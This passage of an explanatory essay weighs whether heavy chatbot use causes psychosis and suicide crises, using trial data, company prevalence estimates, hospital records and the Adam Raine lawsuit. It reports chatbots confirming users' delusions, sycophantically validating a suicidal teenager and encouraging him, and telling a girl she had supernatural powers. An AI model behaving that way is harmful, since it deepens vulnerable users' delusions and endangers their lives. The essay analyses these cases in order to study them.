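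More conversation could also cause harm without any gradual build-up, simply by giving a chatbot more chances to write something dangerous. Suppose that one reply in 10,000 could push a vulnerable person into a crisis. Someone who reads seven replies, as in a typical persuasion experiment, has a 0.07% chance of seeing at least one. For someone who reads 6,000, about as many as in the median crisis log, the chance is:

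1 − (1 − 0.0001)^6,000 ≈ 45%

The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and real replies aren't independent, since a bad reply makes the next one more likely to be bad. Still, the calculation shows that heavy use could be risky even if the 6,000th reply has no more influence than the first.

Chatting can also take time from other things. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on the safety of chatbots for mental health, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as less obvious harms that may come before a more serious breakdown. Heavy use could plausibly lead to mania through lost sleep, even if the chatbot says nothing false. But sleeplessness and withdrawal can also be early symptoms of an illness that began for other reasons.

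Machines have long appeared in delusions that they did not cause. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper about patients with schizophrenia who believed an "influencing machine" controlled them, in some cases through invisible wires attached to the bed. Mehta and colleagues note that radio and television later shaped what people's delusions were about without necessarily causing them. On this view, Finn would have become convinced he was a prophet anyway, and the chatbot only supplied some of the details.

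However, even if this argument is right, a chatbot could still make a delusion worse. According to Mehta and colleagues, delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population. People with a clinically significant delusion differ mainly in how strongly they believe it, how much they think about it and how much it distresses them. Unlike a radio, a chatbot can answer questions about the idea. Discussing it with a chatbot for hours every day could plausibly make someone believe it more strongly and think about it more, turning an odd belief into a disabling one.

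### Signs that distress comes first

Many people turn to chatbots when they feel bad. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that roughly 25% to 50% of people in the available surveys used them for mental health. Those surveys covered the general population in Germany and the United Kingdom, and chatbot users in the United States. With use this common, we would find distressed people among heavy users even if chatbots harmed nobody.

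The best data on who talks more come from the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day but could use it as much as they liked. In a companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) examined what predicted the extra use. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (r = −0.09). The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Squaring it shows that initial socialising accounted for under 1% of the variation in use.

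Use was more strongly linked to later change. People who used ChatGPT more tended to socialise less at the end of the month than at the start (r = −0.217, or about 5% of the variation). The tenth of participants who used it most also became more emotionally dependent on it.

Differences in how much social contact people had before the trial don't seem to explain this link. People who started with little social contact tended to have slightly more of it by the end (r = −0.069 between the starting level and the change). If we adjust for the starting level using these three correlations, the link between use and change in social contact barely moves, from −0.217 to about −0.22.

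Measures taken on the first day still can't account for what happened during the month. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have gone out less and talked to ChatGPT more. The researchers also first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so anyone who became attached within days would already have had a high starting score. Of the 2,539 people who joined the trial, only 981 completed it.

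Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode outside the trial and measured how each person's share of emotional conversations changed from day to day. Among people with at least 14 days of use, the share stayed flat or fell for most and rose steadily for a small group. This is evidence against the idea that heavy use makes most people's conversations increasingly emotional. However, the researchers selected people who were among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on some particular day. If those days were also unusually emotional, the days after them would tend to be less so. The researchers also knew too little about people's lives to tell whether the chatbot or something else caused the rising trends.

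Surveys outside the trial give different results depending on what they measure. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, older people in Guangzhou who used chatbots for company were less lonely than those who didn't. But among users, those more emotionally dependent on the chatbot were lonelier. Using a chatbot for company may reduce loneliness while becoming dependent on it increases loneliness, or the loneliest users may be the ones who become dependent.

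Following people over time doesn't necessarily show which came first either. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports on a study that surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots tended to be more socially anxious at the next survey, and anxious students tended to be lonelier at the one after that. But feeling supported was also directly linked to lower loneliness. The researchers caution that anxious students may seek more support from AI in the first place, and they don't treat any of these links as causal.

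### Illness, drugs and isolation

In a single medical case, many things can go wrong at once. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, intermittent confusion and no sleep. She also had a mild fever and delusions of grandeur, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents then found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. When she had asked about past lives, the chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers.

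Her three months of messages began long before the week of symptoms, so the acute illness can't explain why she started chatting. But infection and a week without sleep could have contributed to her confusion, and the messages might also have been an early sign of something already developing. From a single case, we can't tell what would have happened without one of these factors.

In another case, the patient had taken drugs. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports that the clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, mental state and cooperation with treatment, but not as the main cause.

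*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises Chung and colleagues' review of 36 cases reported in the media. Many of these people used a chatbot every day or for several hours at a time, and the risk factors included earlier psychiatric illness, loneliness and stress. Because heavy use and these risk factors occur together, we can't tell from these cases how much each contributes. But the time from first exposure to harm ranged from under 48 hours to several months, so a crisis doesn't seem to require a long history of use.

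We also can't use such collections to estimate how common short cases are. Journalists had investigated some of the people in the study of 19 chat logs before referring them to Moore and colleagues. Reporters and lawyers can quote far more from a long log, and the chatbot's involvement is easier to see in one.

### A million imaginary users

A simple calculation shows how strong a link between heavy use and crises these other explanations could produce, even if use caused no harm. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 1% of whom are vulnerable. Half of the vulnerable people use it heavily, compared with 5% of everyone else. Each year, 1 in 100 vulnerable people and 1 in 10,000 of the others have a crisis, regardless of how much they chat.

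| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Other people | 49,500 | 940,500 |
| Crises among vulnerable people | 50 | 50 |
| Crises among other people | 5 | 94 |
| Crises per 10,000 users | 10.08 | 1.52 |

Heavy users have about 6.6 times the crisis rate of light users, even though chatting harmed nobody. The rates differ because vulnerable people make up 9% of heavy users but only 0.5% of light users. Forcing every heavy user to cut down would therefore prevent no crises.

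If researchers knew who was vulnerable, they could compare heavy and light users within each group, and the difference in their crisis rates would disappear. In practice they would have to rely on something like a questionnaire. Suppose it identifies 60% of the vulnerable people and never mislabels anyone else. The group it classes as not vulnerable would still include 4,000 vulnerable people, so heavy users in that group would still have about four times the crisis rate of light users. A link that survives adjustment for known risk factors may therefore still come from vulnerability that nobody measured.

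Selective reporting would exaggerate the link further. Heavy users are about 5% of all users and have 28% of the crises. If journalists and lawyers heard about half of the crises among heavy users but only 5% of those among light users, heavy users would account for 79% of the cases the public hears about.

If we change the example so that heavy use doubles the risk of a crisis for vulnerable people and has no effect on the rest, the number of crises among heavy users rises from 55 to 105, and their crisis rate becomes 12.6 times that of light users. Heavy use now harms 50 people who would otherwise have avoided a crisis, but it only doubles the risk, and only for a small minority. Someone who saw only the ratio might conclude that heavy use multiplies the risk by nearly thirteen.

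*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar mechanism, in which a person's vulnerability and pattern of use combine with features of the chatbot, such as sycophancy, to produce delusional thinking. If this is right, the harm needs both heavy use and vulnerability, so asking which one is to blame is partly a mistake. An experiment on healthy volunteers could then find almost no effect, however long it lasted.

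### Estimates from OpenAI and Anthropic

Real population figures are much less complete than the ones in this example. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. PolitiFact calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, the first two figures amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

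Psychosis and suicidal thoughts occur in any population of that size, so these counts don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Without a similar group of people who don't use ChatGPT, we can't tell whether the rates are higher than they would otherwise be.

The estimates may also be quite inaccurate. OpenAI explains that when a problem is rare, even a good test can flag more people who don't have it than people who do. For example, suppose that 3 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that correctly flags all three and wrongly flags four others would give the published figure of 0.07%, even though four of the seven users it flagged had no such signs. The system could also miss people, and OpenAI says that its estimates may change materially as its methods develop.

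The figures don't show how much the flagged people talk, either. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages. That percentage fits if the flagged 0.07% of users write as much as the average user and about one in seven of their messages contains such signs, but it also fits if they write ten times as much and about one in seventy does.

Sharma and colleagues counted conversations instead of people. In 0.076% of conversations with Claude, or about 1 in 1,300, they found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This category includes replies with fabricated information and replies that confirm a delusion. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user's view had actually become distorted, such as the user acting on a false belief. The researchers regard this as a lower bound, because people may not return to tell the chatbot what they did.

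About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. When users seemed more vulnerable, both the potential for distortion and signs that it had occurred were more common. This fits the idea that vulnerability and the chatbot's behaviour combine to produce distortion. But some of the link could come from the method, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript. For example, a user who says that the government is reading his thoughts may get a high rating for vulnerability and, if Claude agrees with him, for distortion as well.

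Counting conversations also gives more weight to heavy users, since someone with fifty conversations in the sampled week had fifty chances to appear in the data. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether it was a person's first or five-hundredth.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. If people enjoy these conversations, they may have more of them. But few people may rate their chats, and those who do could differ from those who don't.

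### What psychiatric records add

Hospital records contain diagnoses, which chat logs usually lack. Olsen and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. Some other patients seemed to benefit from using a chatbot, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

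The 38 patients are about 7 in every 10,000, but this isn't the rate of harm, because a case could appear only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and staff wrote it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, thinks many more cases went undetected. Staff may also have recorded a chatbot as harmful when the patient was getting worse anyway. The number of such notes rose over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. The researchers say their study doesn't demonstrate causation, though Østergaard considers the evidence strong enough to advise caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

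A newer American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, uses the same kind of data, in this case notes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers searched the notes for AI-related words and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They separated people whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse from those who only had delusions about AI or used ChatGPT for things like recipes.

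The researchers then sorted the harmful cases by what the chatbot seemed to have done. It could be a "catalyst" that set off symptoms in a previously healthy person, an "amplifier" of existing symptoms, a "coauthor" that helped develop a harmful story, or the "object" of the delusion. The distinction is useful because only a catalyst would add to the number of people who become ill. But a researcher reading a doctor's notes has to judge which role fits, and can't observe how the patient would have fared without the chatbot. Because every patient in the study had a psychotic disorder, the study also can't show whether people who use chatbots are more likely to develop one.

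| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | conversations with severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | conversations with a severely vulnerable user | about 0.3% |
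| Aarhus University | psychiatric patients with apparent harm from chatbot use | 38 of nearly 54,000 |

Three of these results are roughly 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence, because one is a share of users, one of conversations and one of patients. None of them comes from comparing heavy chatbot users with similar people who use chatbots less.

### The argument over Adam Raine

Courts face the same causal question about individuals. In response to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI said Raine had shown risk factors for suicide long before he began using ChatGPT. PolitiFact reports that the company also cited its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

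Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the family, called it disingenuous for OpenAI to shift the liability. He told PolitiFact that ChatGPT had "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said", given Adam instructions and encouraged him on the night he died.

Both sides could be right about the facts. In the version of the million-user example where heavy use doubles the risk, 100 vulnerable heavy users have a crisis. All of them were vulnerable before they started, but 50 would not have had a crisis with lighter use. Earlier risk factors therefore don't rule out a contribution from the chatbot. The other 50 would have had a crisis anyway, though, and the example gives no way to tell the two groups apart. To decide an individual case, a court has to look at what the chatbot wrote and how the person responded.

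The 100 referrals are similarly ambiguous. They show that ChatGPT often gave the kind of reply that safety experts recommend, but also that the conversations continued after repeated signs of danger.

The family's lawyer complains mainly about particular replies, so their case doesn't depend on showing that the number of messages did the damage. A single message could cause harm if it gives someone dangerous instructions. The months of earlier conversation would matter if they made that reply more likely or led him to trust it.

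### How could researchers isolate the effect of exposure?

Most persuasion experiments recruit from the general public and have the chatbot argue against people's views, while many crisis cases involve vulnerable people whose chatbot affirmed their views. Comparing the two therefore can't show the effect of exposure alone.

A cleaner experiment would randomly assign the number of sessions, which the trials by Kirk and colleagues did not do. For example, researchers could give everyone the same chatbot and topic, randomly assign each person two, ten or twenty sessions over a month, and schedule everyone's last session for the same day.

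For people who already use chatbots heavily, it would be more ethical to reduce exposure than to increase it. Researchers could randomly offer half of them a daily time limit. Some would ignore it, so the comparison has to take that into account:

effect of one daily hour = difference in average outcome ÷ difference in average daily hours

Suppose the group with the limit averages one hour a day and scores 27 on a 100-point distress scale, while the other group averages two hours and scores 30. The estimated effect is 3 points per daily hour. This estimate is valid only if the limit affects distress solely by changing time spent chatting. If people resent the limit, or switch to another chatbot that the researchers can't see, the estimate will be wrong.

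Crises are too rare for most trials of this kind to detect an increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, researchers would need roughly 2,300 vulnerable people per group. For a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, they would need about 235,000 per group. A more realistic trial would measure milder outcomes that might come before a crisis, such as lost sleep or growing certainty in an unusual belief, and would stop for anyone who got worse.

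Chatbot companies could reach much larger numbers by introducing a product change at different times in different places. If a reminder to take a break reaches one region in March and another in June, researchers can compare how wellbeing changes in both regions during the spring:

effect of the reminder = change in the March region − change in the June region

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influences both regions equally, such as exams or a news story about chatbots. This works only if the two regions would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

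In 2025 OpenAI added break reminders for long sessions and also updated the model. It estimates that unsatisfactory replies to people with possible signs of psychosis or mania fell by 65%, but this measures the chatbot's behaviour, not how its users fared. Even if users did better afterwards, we couldn't tell whether shorter sessions had helped, because the replies changed too. To study the effect of exposure, a company would need to introduce the reminders without changing the model at the same time.

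Simple before-and-after comparisons are even weaker. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common in user feedback after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. They don't attribute the rise to the models, because the kinds of people who gave feedback may also have changed. The family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old student who died by suicide in July 2025, says that his casual chats became intensely emotional after OpenAI released GPT-4o. But he might have grown closer to the chatbot over that time even with the old model.

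Researchers can also link people's chat logs to repeated measures of their wellbeing. Phang and colleagues did this for the 981 people in the four-week trial, who answered questions about their mood after each daily session and about their emotional state every week. They also matched logs with a survey for about 400 ordinary ChatGPT users, but those people answered it only once. With weekly measures over a year or more, researchers could see whether a person's use tends to rise before or after their sleep and mood get worse. The order alone wouldn't prove causation, but it would be more convincing if combined with a randomly timed limit or reminder.

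Researchers may have to study rare crises by working backwards from hospital records. In a case-control study, they would compare people who had a first episode of psychosis with similar people who had not, looking at each group's chatbot use in the months before the illness began. They would need dated logs from both groups, because patients may remember their use differently once they blame it for their illness. The report on the patient with drug-induced mania recommends that doctors routinely ask which chatbots a patient uses, how often and for what purpose. If doctors asked every patient, the records would also include heavy users who came to no harm.
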